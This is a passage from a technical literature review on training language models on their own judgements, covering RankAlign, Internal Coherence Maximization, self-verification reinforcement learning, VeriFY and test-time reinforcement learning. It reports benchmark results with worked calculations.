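Rodriguez and colleagues scored the generators by how highly they ranked right answers. A right answer scores 100 if it is the model's most probable next token, 50 if it comes second and 10 if it comes tenth. The table gives average scores before and after training the generator to follow the verifier.

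| Task | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Category words | 19.4 → 43.1 | 9.7 → 49.6 | not tested |
| Synonyms in context | 17.9 → 19.2 | 23.6 → 23.3 | 15.4 → 0.0 |
| Last word of a passage | 79.0 → 68.8 | 80.5 → 57.3 | not tested |
| Trivia answers | 52.8 → 17.0 | 47.3 → 20.2 | 54.6 → 37.7 |

The improvement on category words is evidence that a model's verdicts can guide its answers. In Gemma, the rank score of wrong categories fell from 1.6 to 1.1. It would have risen if the model had only learned to continue "A bee is a kind of" with a category instead of an adjective. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct examples raised the right words further, to 72.7, but also raised the wrong ones to 11.0.

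On trivia, the same training did serious damage, even though the correlation between answers and verdicts rose from 19 to 30 per cent for Gemma and from 13 to 54 per cent for Llama. The training data may explain much of the damage. Half the candidates for category words were wrong, so ranking them could teach the model to separate right from wrong. The trivia set contained only right answers, so every comparison trained the model to rank one right answer below another, which it could do by making the lower-ranked answer less likely.

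Rodriguez and colleagues offer a different explanation for why this variant closed the gap less well than the main version did. They suspect that the generator is better calibrated than the verifier, meaning that its probabilities more closely match how often it is right. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities, whereas they think the ability to judge comes more from later training, which can upset calibration. If so, this variant trains the better-calibrated scores to match the worse ones. The idea is plausible, but two of the three models had not been through that later training, so in their case the explanation would have to be that their ability to judge was still underdeveloped. The idea is also compatible with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that verdicts rank facts better than answer probabilities do. They ranked candidate answers to one question at a time, and a verifier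 can do that well even if its confidence isn't comparable across questions.

A second method in the paper supports this reading. Direct preference optimisation, a common training technique, makes one answer to a question more likely and another less likely. When the verifier chose which answer to make more likely, the rank score improved in all five combinations of model and task that Rodriguez and colleagues report. The gain was tiny for Gemma on category words, from 19.4 to 20.1, but large for Llama, from 9.7 to 37.3. (The paper labels this version "G2V", although it labels its own method in the same direction "V2G".) These tests did not include trivia, for which the data contained no wrong answers.

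RankAlign also shows that a measure of agreement can rise even as the verifier gets worse at accepting right answers. When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained to make its verdicts follow its answers, the correlation between the two on trivia rose from 19 to 65 per cent, but the share of right answers it accepted fell from 64 per cent to zero. The loss depends on the order in which the verifier ranks answers, not on where it switches from "Yes" to "No", so a verifier can satisfy it while rejecting every answer, as long as it ranks them in the right order.

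The paper's rerun of consistency fine-tuning went wrong in the opposite way. Because the trivia data contained only correct answers, every verdict in training was "Yes", without the randomisation that Li and colleagues had used. Gemma then approved 99.9 per cent of its own answers, up from 80.9. Its rank score on trivia rose from 52.8 to 59.3, most likely because of outside labels rather than agreement training. The answers it trained on came from the dataset, and ordinary fine-tuning on those answers also reached 59.3.

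### Labels that predict one another

A model can also judge many answers at once and look for the verdicts that fit together best. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do this with an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM. It starts with a set of unlabelled claims, for example proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and searches for a "True" or "False" label for each. The score of a complete set of labels is

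U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

Here xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. To compute each term, the model reads the other claims with their labels and predicts the missing label. This part of the score is closely related to the coherence score that Qiu and colleagues analyse, but applied to verdicts rather than answers. The second part counts contradictions, such as when two solutions to the same problem reach different results but are both labelled "True". Without it, the search can end up giving every claim the same label, which is easy to predict but useless.

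The search begins with random labels on a few claims, typically eight. It then picks a claim, gives it the label the model finds most probable given the other labels, and repairs any contradiction this creates by trying the consistent combinations. The search keeps the new label if the score improves. If the score falls by d, it keeps the label with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that declines as the search goes on. With the published settings, T starts at 10, so the search keeps a change that lowers the score by 5 points 61 per cent of the time. After 2,560 steps, T has fallen to about 1.1 and that chance to about 1 per cent. Early mistakes are therefore easy to undo, and the labels later settle. Finally, the experimenters fine-tune the model on the labels or put them in its prompt as examples.

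The score does not measure truth, so labels that sorted claims by popularity might predict one another just as well. The wording of the prompt directs the search towards truth, because it ends "I think this Claim is" and leaves the model to add "True" or "False".

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama models that had only been pretrained. It matched training on the correct labels at judging school mathematics solutions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It beat training on labels from paid annotators at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies. In another task, the model had to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM and training on correct labels both reached 80 per cent accuracy, while people reached about 60, so human labels would have limited the model's accuracy.

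All of these results concern judging. The mathematics test, for instance, measured whether the model could mark solutions, not whether it could solve problems. ICM improves the verifier, so getting better answers still requires training a generator with the verifier's verdicts.

Wen and colleagues did this once to build a chat assistant. They used ICM to label 6,000 pairs of replies from the data Anthropic had used for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a reward model based on the older Claude 3 Haiku on these labels, used it to label the rest of the nearly 400,000 pairs, and trained a final reward model on all of them. The final model picked the better reply on a standard test 75.0 per cent of the time, compared with 72.2 per cent for one trained on Anthropic's human labels. They then used each of these two reward models to train a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku by reinforcement learning. The assistant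 trained without human labels won 60 per cent of direct comparisons with the other.

That result is about generation, but it concerns how helpful replies are, which is largely a matter of taste. The reward model behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the replies, so a higher score may reflect a closer match to what that model rewards. Both assistants were also well behind the Haiku that Anthropic had released, which was trained for much longer and won 92 per cent of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant.

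Human labels worked better than ICM when the model was stronger and the labels were plentiful. With 5,000 human-labelled pairs, a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet did better on average than one trained by ICM. The difference was clearest on two hard sets, one of them mathematical, where most reward models scored close to chance and the human-supervised Sonnet reached 66 per cent. Wen and colleagues conclude that good labels can add to what a model already has, which ICM can't do.

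They also built a task on which ICM was bound to fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than chance. They describe the concept as not salient to the model, which did not associate "a better poem" with the sun. Coherence among the model's judgements could not reveal a preference that only the experimenters knew. This limitation matters less for facts, which are at least sometimes in the training data, than for the tastes of a particular person.

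### How much of the gain needs the search

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM mattered in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026). In one test, they put a few claims in the prompt, randomly labelled half of them "True" and half "False", and asked the model to judge a new claim. This recovered between 53 and 93 per cent of the difference in performance between a model given no examples and one given many correctly labelled examples. When the model had to choose between two replies, a single randomly labelled example brought its performance within one percentage point of that with correct labels.

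Random labels contain no information about which claims are right, so the model can only learn from them what the task looks like and what form its verdict should take. A large part of ICM's apparent success therefore looks like the effect of learning a format, here for verdicts instead of answers. Removing a space from the end of the original prompts also improved the results. In the text Llama learned from, such a space usually comes before a number, so the model's most likely next tokens had mostly been numbers.

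In mathematics, accuracy levelled off at about 61 per cent with random labels but reached 68 per cent with correct ones. Shrivastava and colleagues closed most of this gap by giving the model its own verdicts as examples for a second round of verdicts, and by removing contradictions. Together, these two steps recovered 83 to 100 per cent of the benefit of correct examples and 91 to 99 per cent of the benefit of fine-tuning on correct labels, using a small fraction of the computation that ICM needs.

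The good results did not hold when the training set grew from 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Fine-tuning on correct labels gained roughly ten more points, while the methods without labels gained less, usually nothing, and some fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues think that the larger runs with correct labels taught the model something new, and that the small runs were therefore easy to match. They did not run ICM itself at the larger size.

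Shrivastava and colleagues found that, for TruthfulQA, the rule against contradictions used the answer key. It required two answers to the same question to share a label whenever the key gave them the same one. For example, a question might ask for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, with London and Rome among the wrong answers. Once the model rejects London, the rule makes it reject Rome. The TruthfulQA result therefore did not come from the model's judgement alone. They also ran the published code with settings that the original team had confirmed. The labels improved at first but got worse as the search went on, so a user without correct labels would not know when to stop. On pairs of replies, accuracy rose to about 75 per cent and then fell to about 46. On blog posts, it reached 65 per cent and then gradually fell to 60.

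A researcher who supervised the follow-up first praised the method in the online discussion of *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, a post announcing it, but later added a note doubting that mutual predictability contributed much to its results.

Some evidence points the other way. Wen and colleagues found that their labels worked much better than equally accurate labels with randomly scattered errors. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, repeated this comparison on survey opinions, using ICM to find the answers that people of a given country or political party would give. They put the labels in the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. On two sets of survey questions, ICM's labels beat equally accurate but less coherent ones by about eight percentage points.

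Both sets of findings can be right. If the errors in a model's examples follow a pattern, the model can learn it, while scattered errors only add noise. Coherent labels would then be useful, but finding them would not require a compute-intensive search, because a model that takes its earlier labels into account when labelling new claims also produces coherent labels.

Mahbub and colleagues also tested generation, which most studies of ICM leave out. The model read answers to political questions that ICM had marked as typical of a party's supporters, and then wrote its own answer to a new question. Another model scored how well the answer represented that group, out of 5. Answers written with ICM's examples scored 4.29, against 4.44 with examples that people had labelled, and both scored well above answers written without examples. The improvement was in expressing a point of view, and the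 task did not test factual knowledge. On national survey questions, however, ICM's labels brought no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia and made the predictions for Brazil worse. The smallest OLMo model, with 7 billion weights, did worse with ICM's examples than without any on three of the four tasks.

### When coherent verdicts follow something else

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to moral judgements, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. The results agreed with people's verdicts at least 81 per cent of the time for all four models they tried. ICM did best on everyday morality, where Mistral-7B rose from 67 to 96 per cent, and worst on comparing how pleasant two outcomes were, where the same model rose only from 49 to 60. Because people's answers were the standard, the test could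 not show a model judging better than people.

One of their results needs particular caution. They asked the models about thousands of statements that some group has a human right, such as "women have the right to equal pay", and counted every failure to affirm one as an error. ICM's error rate was 4.1 per cent, against 12 per cent for the untrained models. But labelling every statement "True" would have produced no errors, and giving everything the same label is the shortcut that mutual predictability favours.

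A stricter test makes truth compete with another feature that the model easily notices. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built such tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested several kinds of probe and the method that feeds verdicts back as examples, which they used instead of ICM or fine-tuning on the verdicts because it takes less compute. In one test, the model saw a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, together with a character who endorsed one of them at random. The accuracy of most methods dropped by more than ten points. Extra punctuation in one solution lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two, so the damage seems to grow with how noticeable the distraction is.

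In another test, the claims came from a fact-checking website and leaned politically left or right. The task was to identify the correct claims, but nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than the facts. The human simulator illustrates this failure in theory. A commenter in the discussion of ICM had described a milder case, in which a model labelling everyday dilemmas ended up sorting them into restraint and bold action, a consistent distinction that nobody had asked for.

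Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. The methods assigned about as much confidence to the opinions as to the mathematics. Agreement training on these judgements would push a model's political answers in one direction as strongly as it corrected the model's mathematics, and no benchmark with an answer key would reveal the shift.

### Training factual answers on the model's own confidence

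The studies discussed so far either left the accuracy of factual answers unchanged or reduced it. *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (2024) tries to improve it directly by training models in the Llama family on their own judgements. The model writes responses, rates their factual accuracy, and learns to produce the ones it rated higher. It has no access to an encyclopedia or human fact-checkers.

The method raised accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA by roughly 13 per cent. In one version, the model simply gave the probability that a statement was true. In a second, the experimenters first trained it to judge better, a step they call self-knowledge tuning. The second version scored about 12 per cent higher on a measure of whether written answers are both true and informative, and about 4 per cent higher on FActScore, which breaks a text such as a biography into single claims and checks each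 one. This version also beat FactTune-MC, an earlier method that estimates confidence from repeated samples. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025), which restates the work, attributes the gain to confidence estimates that separate true content from false more precisely.

This agrees with the theory that a better verifier allows a larger gain. It also makes it important to know how the verifier improved. If the model learned to judge from reference answers, some of the improvement in its writing came from outside labels, even if no labels were used to train the writing directly.

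These scores are also a poor guide to whether a model states facts it used to leave out. Choosing from a list is closer to verification than to generation, and in open writing a model can become more accurate by leaving out what it doubts. Suppose it used to make ten claims about a person, six of them true, and after training makes five, four of them true. The share of true claims has risen from 60 to 80 per cent. The model makes three fewer false claims, which is worthwhile, but the reader also learns two fewer facts. Counting informative answers guards against a model that declines to answer, but an answer can stay informative and still drop its riskier details. Li and colleagues' trivia test measures extraction more directly, because the model had to give the right name to score, and agreement training hardly helped it do so.

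## Training on judging alone, with correct labels supplied

Agreement training can only pass on information already in a model's verdicts, and on trivia the verdicts contained little. Labels from outside the model can improve the verdicts. If training uses these labels to reward only verdicts, any improvement in the model's answers must come from something that judging and answering share. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of training on mathematics problems in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*.

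The experimenters used three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. At each training step, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 128 problems, and a program labelled every solution right or wrong by comparing its final answer with a reference answer. The experimenters threw out garbled and overlong solutions, along with every problem on which all eight solutions were wrong. They then picked 128 of the remaining solutions, half right and half wrong, from varied problems. The model judged each of the selected solutions eight times and received a reward only when its verdict matched the label.

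The update depends on how each reward compares with the other seven:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) ÷ standard deviation of the eight rewards

Suppose two of the eight verdicts are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right verdicts have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. Each output includes the reasoning that leads to the verdict, so training also makes the reasoning behind right verdicts more probable. If all eight verdicts are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

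For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained a second copy of each model with the usual reward for right answers, on the same problems and for the same 1,000 steps. The table shows average results on six sets of mathematics problems, with length in tokens.

| Model size (billions of weights) | Trained to answer: accuracy | Trained to judge: accuracy | Trained to answer: length | Trained to judge: length |
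| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

A model trained only to judge answers solved problems about as well as one trained only to solve them, and with much shorter reasoning. The clearest exception was AIME25, a competition from 2025, where the largest model scored 11.7 per cent after training on judging and 18.1 per cent after training on solving, a difference of about two problems out of 30. AIME25 is also the only one of the six test sets that postdates Qwen2.5, so the model can't have seen its problems in pretraining. But training on judging also did worse on AMC23, an older competition, at both 3 billion weights (46.7 per cent against 50.9) and 7 billion (59.7 against 65.3), so the newness of the problems doesn't fully explain the gap.

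### How much better than no training

The main results don't include the models' accuracy before training, so the two kinds of training could have matched because both worked or because neither did.

A separate test of the smallest model does include the untrained version. It used four of the six sets and counted the most common of 32 answers to each question as the model's final answer. The untrained model averaged 23.1 per cent, the one trained to answer 23.4 and the one trained to judge 25.1. Training to judge therefore added about two points, compared with 0.3 for training to answer, the baseline in the main results.

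Scoring only a model's most common answer misses gains from sharpening, where training makes that answer more frequent without changing it. Ordinary training may therefore have helped single answers more than this test suggests. The two-point gain is a sign of something more than sharpening, because on some questions the most common answer must have changed from wrong to right. The gains are small, though. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the score rose from 52.2 to 55.2 per cent, or 15 problems.

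*VeriThinker* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a different team, reports that the largest model scored 78.6 per cent on MATH500 before either kind of training. In the self-verification experiments, the same model scored 70.9 per cent after training on answers and 74.7 per cent after training on judging. Both teams sampled answers at the same settings, but their prompts and graders may have differed, so the lower scores don't establish that training did harm. No gain has been demonstrated for the largest model either.

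On MATH500, the untrained model used 635 tokens per problem, the one trained to judge used 783, and the one trained to answer used 2,437. The model trained to judge therefore seems to reason more briefly than the one trained to answer because ordinary training nearly quadrupled the length of the reasoning, while training on judging left it roughly unchanged.

### Judging helps answering more than the reverse

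Chen and colleagues also asked whether learning to generate answers improves a model's judging. They had every model judge solutions written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that were right.

| Model size (billions of weights) | Untrained | Trained to answer | Trained to judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
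| 7 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

In the two smaller models, learning to answer did not improve judging, and at 3 billion weights judging got worse. Learning to judge did improve answering, and Chen and colleagues call this difference a persistent asymmetry. But it almost disappeared at 7 billion weights, where training on answers improved judging by 4.4 points and training on judging improved it by 5.0.

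These scores also depend on how many of the solutions were correct. The model that wrote them scored 94 per cent on MATH500 in *VeriThinker*'s measurements, so a verifier that approved everything would do very well on that part of the test. The smallest model scored 45.6 before training, which suggests that it rejected many correct solutions. Training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions may have raised its score partly by removing that bias.

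Another experiment tested more directly whether judging carries over to answering. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rewrote the opening steps of solutions to 1,545 problems and inserted mistakes. The 7-billion-parameter models had to continue from these openings. The model trained to judge reached the right answer clearly more often than the untrained one, while the model trained to answer improved only slightly. Finding a mistake in a partial solution is close to what the training to judge had rewarded, but here the model also had to fix the mistake and finish the problem.

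If judging and answering teach a model partly different things, training on both should work better than training on either alone. Chen and colleagues alternated between the two within the same 1,000 steps, and average accuracy rose to 22.7, 29.4 and 40.3 per cent for the three model sizes. This was better than training on answers alone at every size, but no better than training on judging alone at 3 billion weights.

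### Other ways of teaching a model to judge

*VeriThinker* used ordinary fine-tuning instead of rewards. It trained reasoning models on about 340,000 problems with solutions, to reply with one of two fixed sentences, one approving the solution and the other doubting it. The purpose was to shorten the models' reasoning. Such models often write "Wait" and recheck a correct step, and deciding whether to recheck is itself a judgement.

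Across MATH500 and two AIME competitions, training raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy from 62.3 to 64.0 per cent and shortened its reasoning by 30 per cent. Accuracy rose from 71.2 to 74.3 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter version, but only from 55.1 to 55.5 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model. Reasoning became 41 per cent shorter on problems that the trained model answered correctly and only 8 per cent shorter on the others. When the experimenters changed a correct step such as 3×7 = 21 to 3×7 = 27, the probability of "Wait" rose slightly instead of falling as it did after correct steps.

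Shorter reasoning can't explain all of the gain in accuracy. The team also trained three Qwen2.5 models that don't reason at length, and their MATH500 scores rose by 1.6 to 3.2 points although their answers stayed about the same length.

The experimenters also altered the labels. In one version, they trained the model to approve wrong solutions and doubt right ones, and in another, to reply "North" to right solutions and "South" to wrong ones. Both worked about as well as the normal labels, making reasoning much shorter while accuracy held steady or rose slightly. Only random labels failed to shorten the reasoning. The model therefore had to learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but the names it used for them didn't matter. Agreement between the model's answers and its verdicts cannot explain these results, since a model trained on reversed labels would reject its own right answers.

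In *JudgeRLVR*, Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to finding no transfer. They trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights to judge solutions for 145 steps, then to solve problems for 105. The model averaged 79.8 per cent on mathematics, against 76.1 after 250 steps of ordinary training, and its reasoning took 14,800 tokens rather than 23,400. When they stopped after the judging stage, the model scored 87.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME, against 85.7 before any training, a gain of less than half a problem out of 30. Its reasoning also grew slightly longer, from 20,800 tokens to 22,400. Learning to judge seems to have prepared this model to benefit from practice at answering, but did little by itself to improve its answers.

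Written critiques might teach a model more than bare verdicts, which contain very little information. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained models on 50,000 critiques that point out errors in solutions and suggest improvements. The score of one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rose from 37.8 to 57.1 per cent across six sets of mathematics problems. Training it to imitate solutions by GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that wrote the critiques, raised its score to only 50.4 per cent. With shorter critiques, similar in length to ordinary training examples, it still reached 55.2 per cent, so the advantage did not come from longer training texts.

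The critiques brought in a great deal of outside information, because GPT-4o was explaining mathematics to a weaker model. When the smaller GPT-4o-mini wrote the critiques, the average fell to 52.0. The starting point also exaggerates the gain, since these models had only been pretrained and had never practised answering in a benchmark's format. Learning to write critiques did not make the models reliable judges of their own work either, so successful self-checking does not explain the improvement in their answers. When Wang and colleagues had models criticise and revise their own answers, the results were worse than when the models simply answered, because the models missed real errors and flagged correct solutions.

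Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, also trained a verifier to explain errors, but without a stronger model as its teacher. A model can often find the flaw in a solution when it can see the reference solution, so they used a copy of the model with the reference as the teacher and trained a copy without it to give the same feedback. Qwen3-8B then used the trained verifier's criticism to revise its solutions for up to 20 rounds. On hard mathematics problems, this roughly doubled accuracy compared with an untrained verifier. Rewarding the verifier only for correct verdicts helped only marginally. This weak result for verdict training is not evidence against transfer, because the model that wrote the solutions was a separate copy whose weights never changed.

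In a later experiment, Wu and Raghunathan did train the model that wrote the solutions. They started from a copy that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning, let it revise its work in response to feedback, and rewarded it when the final answer was right. Its first attempts, made before any feedback, also improved, from 36.7 to 47.7 per cent correct on hard problems and from 10.7 to 14.7 per cent on the hardest. Continuing the ordinary reinforcement learning brought no gain. But most of the improvement came from practice at revising, with reference answers deciding the reward, rather than from better judging. Across both groups of problems, first attempts rose from 23.7 to 31.2 per cent with the trained verifier, and about four-fifths of that gain remained (a rise to 29.8 per cent) when the model gave itself feedback without any verifier training.

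### A skill that carries over, not a stored answer brought out

These studies make it likely that learning to judge answers to math problems can help a model solve such problems, usually raising its score by a few points. They are poor evidence that the training draws out knowledge the model already had, and the design used by Chen and colleagues shows why.

The model was rewarded for its verdicts instead of its answers, but the rewards still depended on the reference answer to every problem, so the labels carried the same outside information as in ordinary training. For example, a label that marks a solution ending in 42 as right shows that the answer is 42.

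The training also left out the problems where extraction would be needed. The experimenters discarded any problem for which all eight solutions were wrong. A right answer with a probability of 2 per cent appears among eight samples only about 15 per cent of the time, so the model mostly practised on problems it could already sometimes solve. This was sensible, because such problems make better practice, but it meant that the method worked mainly with answers the model already gave.

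A simple explanation for the transfer in mathematics is that a model can judge a solution by working through the problem and comparing results. Correct verdicts then tend to come from correct working, so rewarding the verdict also strengthens the working. This could also explain the asymmetry in the smaller models, because a model can solve a problem without ever having to judge a finished solution. Recalling an isolated fact involves no such working, so a similar transfer is less likely for facts.

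Part of the advantage over ordinary training may also come from shorter answers. Chen and colleagues cut answers off at 10,240 tokens. On the 2024 AIME, the largest model averaged 7,053 tokens after training on answers, so many of its attempts probably hit this limit before reaching a result. After training on judging, it averaged 1,575 tokens and scored higher, 19.4 per cent against 16.3. Long answers did not always lower scores, however. On the 2025 AIME, the model trained on answers averaged 6,397 tokens and did much better than the one trained to judge.

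The study reports the average accuracy of 16 answers per question but not how often at least one of them was right. That figure would help to show whether training led the model to new solutions or only made it more likely to give solutions it could already produce. The study also has no control with uninformative rewards, although Duo and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can improve scores even when the rewards are spurious.

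### Factual questions: more right answers, or fewer answers

*Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to facts. Its method, VeriFY, trains a model to check its answer before giving it. The model answers a question, writes and answers a related one, then answers the original question again, taking the result into account. For instance, a model that first names Toronto as the capital of Canada might then write a question about which city houses the Canadian Parliament. The model gives its answer only if its two answers to the original question match, and otherwise declines.

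The experimenters built the training examples from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The model being trained supplied the answers, and a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the checking questions and compared the answers. The experimenters then used outside labels to keep only examples where the first answer was right and the second confirmed it, or where the first was wrong and the second contradicted it. They left the wrong answers out of the training loss to avoid teaching the model its own errors, although the model still saw those answers as context.

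Altinisik and colleagues report that VeriFY reduced false answers by 9.7 to 53.3 per cent and right answers only slightly. The table shows the two effects separately for one version of the method, which excludes everything up to the last wrong answer from the training loss. The figures are percentages of the TriviaQA test questions. "Right answers withheld" counts questions that the model answered correctly before training and declined to answer afterwards.

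| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right answers withheld | Net right answers gained elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.5 → 55.5 | 40.8 → 19.6 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0 → 74.7 | 22.0 → 10.0 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.1 → 51.7 | 42.8 → 10.4 | 9.2 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.8 → 70.9 | 23.1 → 7.2 | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.5 → 52.2 | 40.5 → 19.1 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
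| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 → 61.1 | 32.2 → 10.5 | 7.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.5 → 62.4 | 21.4 → 12.7 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9 → 75.8 | 14.8 → 9.7 | 5.3 | 1.2 |

Every model gave fewer right answers after training, but a larger share of the answers it gave were right. When Gemma-2-9B answered, it was right 88 per cent of the time, up from 78.

Only the last column, which is calculated from the others, could be a sign of extraction. Gemma-2-9B stopped answering some questions that it used to get right, which alone would have lowered its score by 4.5 points to 72.5 per cent. It scored 74.7 per cent, so it must have given new right answers to at least 2.2 per cent of the questions. Its wrong answers fell by 12 points, of which roughly ten became refusals and the other two became right answers.

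Even the two points may not be recovered knowledge. A model that wavers between a right and a wrong answer will sometimes switch between them by chance. A switch to the right answer counts as a gain, but after a switch to the wrong one, the check will often make the model decline, so chance alone can produce a net gain. The largest figure, for Llama-3.2-3B, has another likely source. It had declined 15 per cent of the questions before training, and some of its new right answers may come from attempting them.

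Models can also detect doubtful answers without this training. Altinisik and colleagues had untrained models answer each question several times and withhold the answer unless at least half of the repetitions supported it. For Gemma-2-9B, this gave 74.0 per cent right answers and 11.3 per cent wrong ones, almost the same as VeriFY. The training made more difference in some smaller models, which were bad at comparing their own answers. Qwen2.5-3B gave 14.8 per cent right answers with the repeated-answer method and 52.2 per cent after training.

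What the models learned depended on their own knowledge. Gemma-2-9B declined about 15 per cent of the questions after training on its own examples, but only 1.5 per cent after training on examples from Qwen2.5-7B. Training on another model's uncertainty apparently taught it little about recognising its own. This fits evidence from probes that a model's internal activity contains signs of its own errors, but VeriFY uses those signs to decide whether to answer, not to find a better answer.

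Altinisik and colleagues used conflicting answers only to teach the model when to decline, even if one of the answers was right. In one published training example, the model was asked who was president of the United States when the first Peanuts cartoon appeared, and it answered Eisenhower. When asked which leader held office in the year the strip first appeared, it correctly answered Truman, and it gave Truman again when it returned to the original question. Because the answers conflicted, the example trained the model to reply that it did not have sufficient knowledge. Gemma-3-27B was given the right answer when it wrote the checking question, and the question's wording might have helped the model, although Gemma's instructions forbade hints. But the model produced the name itself. The labels could have identified Truman as the better of the two answers, and training could have taught the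 model to give it.

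## Reinforcement learning with the model's own judgement as the reward

Without labels, training has to rely on the model itself to determine which of two conflicting answers is better. Researchers have tried three kinds of reward. A confidence reward is higher when the model gives its own answer a higher probability. A majority-vote reward goes to answers that match the most common one among many sampled for the same question. A verdict reward is based on a separate prompt, in which the model reads a proposed answer and judges whether it is correct.

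Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 eight times, and gets 398 five times and the correct answer, 408, three times. A vote rewards 398, and a confidence reward would probably favour it too, since the model gives it most often. A verdict could still reject 398 if the model redoes the multiplication correctly while checking. Only the verdict is verification in the ordinary sense, because confidence and votes measure how strongly the model favours an answer without requiring the model to examine it.

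### How repeated votes strengthen one answer

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on test questions without the correct answers, a method they call test-time reinforcement learning. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and the most common final answer serves as the label. Training then uses 32 of the solutions, with a reward of 1 for those that reach that answer and 0 for the rest.

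If a wrong answer has a probability of 40 per cent, the right one 30 per cent, and various others share the remaining 30, the wrong answer will usually win the vote. The regularised optimum derived earlier multiplies the odds of a rewarded answer by e^(1/β), which is about 2.72 when β is 1. The new probabilities are

wrong answer: (0.40 × 2.72) / (0.40 × 2.72 + 0.60) = 0.64

right answer: 0.30 / (0.40 × 2.72 + 0.60) = 0.18

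The right answer's probability has fallen by two-fifths. Two more rounds would raise the wrong answer's probability to 83 and then 93 per cent. If the right answer had started at 40 per cent, the same process would have raised its probability instead.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that this process makes the probability of the answer that wins the first vote converge to 1. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) The total probability of all other answers eventually shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round. The theorem assumes that the same answer wins every vote, which is likely if the model draws many samples, and that every update makes that answer more probable. The proof needs a slightly stronger condition, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum.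 If every update reaches the optimum and β is 1, the total probability of the other answers eventually falls to about 37 per cent of its previous value each round.

In the derivation, the penalty for change is also measured from the model at the start of each round, not from the original model. If it were measured from the original, the wrong answer in the example would stop at 64 per cent. In practice this makes little difference, because developers usually set the penalty very low or leave it out. He et al. trained without a penalty by default, and adding a weak one barely delayed the later decline.

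They checked the theorem's assumptions on four mathematics problems, with 1,024 samples per round. On each problem, the winning answer stayed the same throughout, and its share of the samples rose from between 7 and 15 per cent at the start to at least 98.5 per cent after 50 rounds.

### Scores above the predicted ceiling

If the theorem held for every question in a test, the model's final accuracy would equal the share of questions on which the right answer won the first vote. The gains Zuo and colleagues report are often larger than this would allow. The table shows the average accuracy of single answers before and after training, in per cent. GPQA is a set of graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions.

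| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH500 | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

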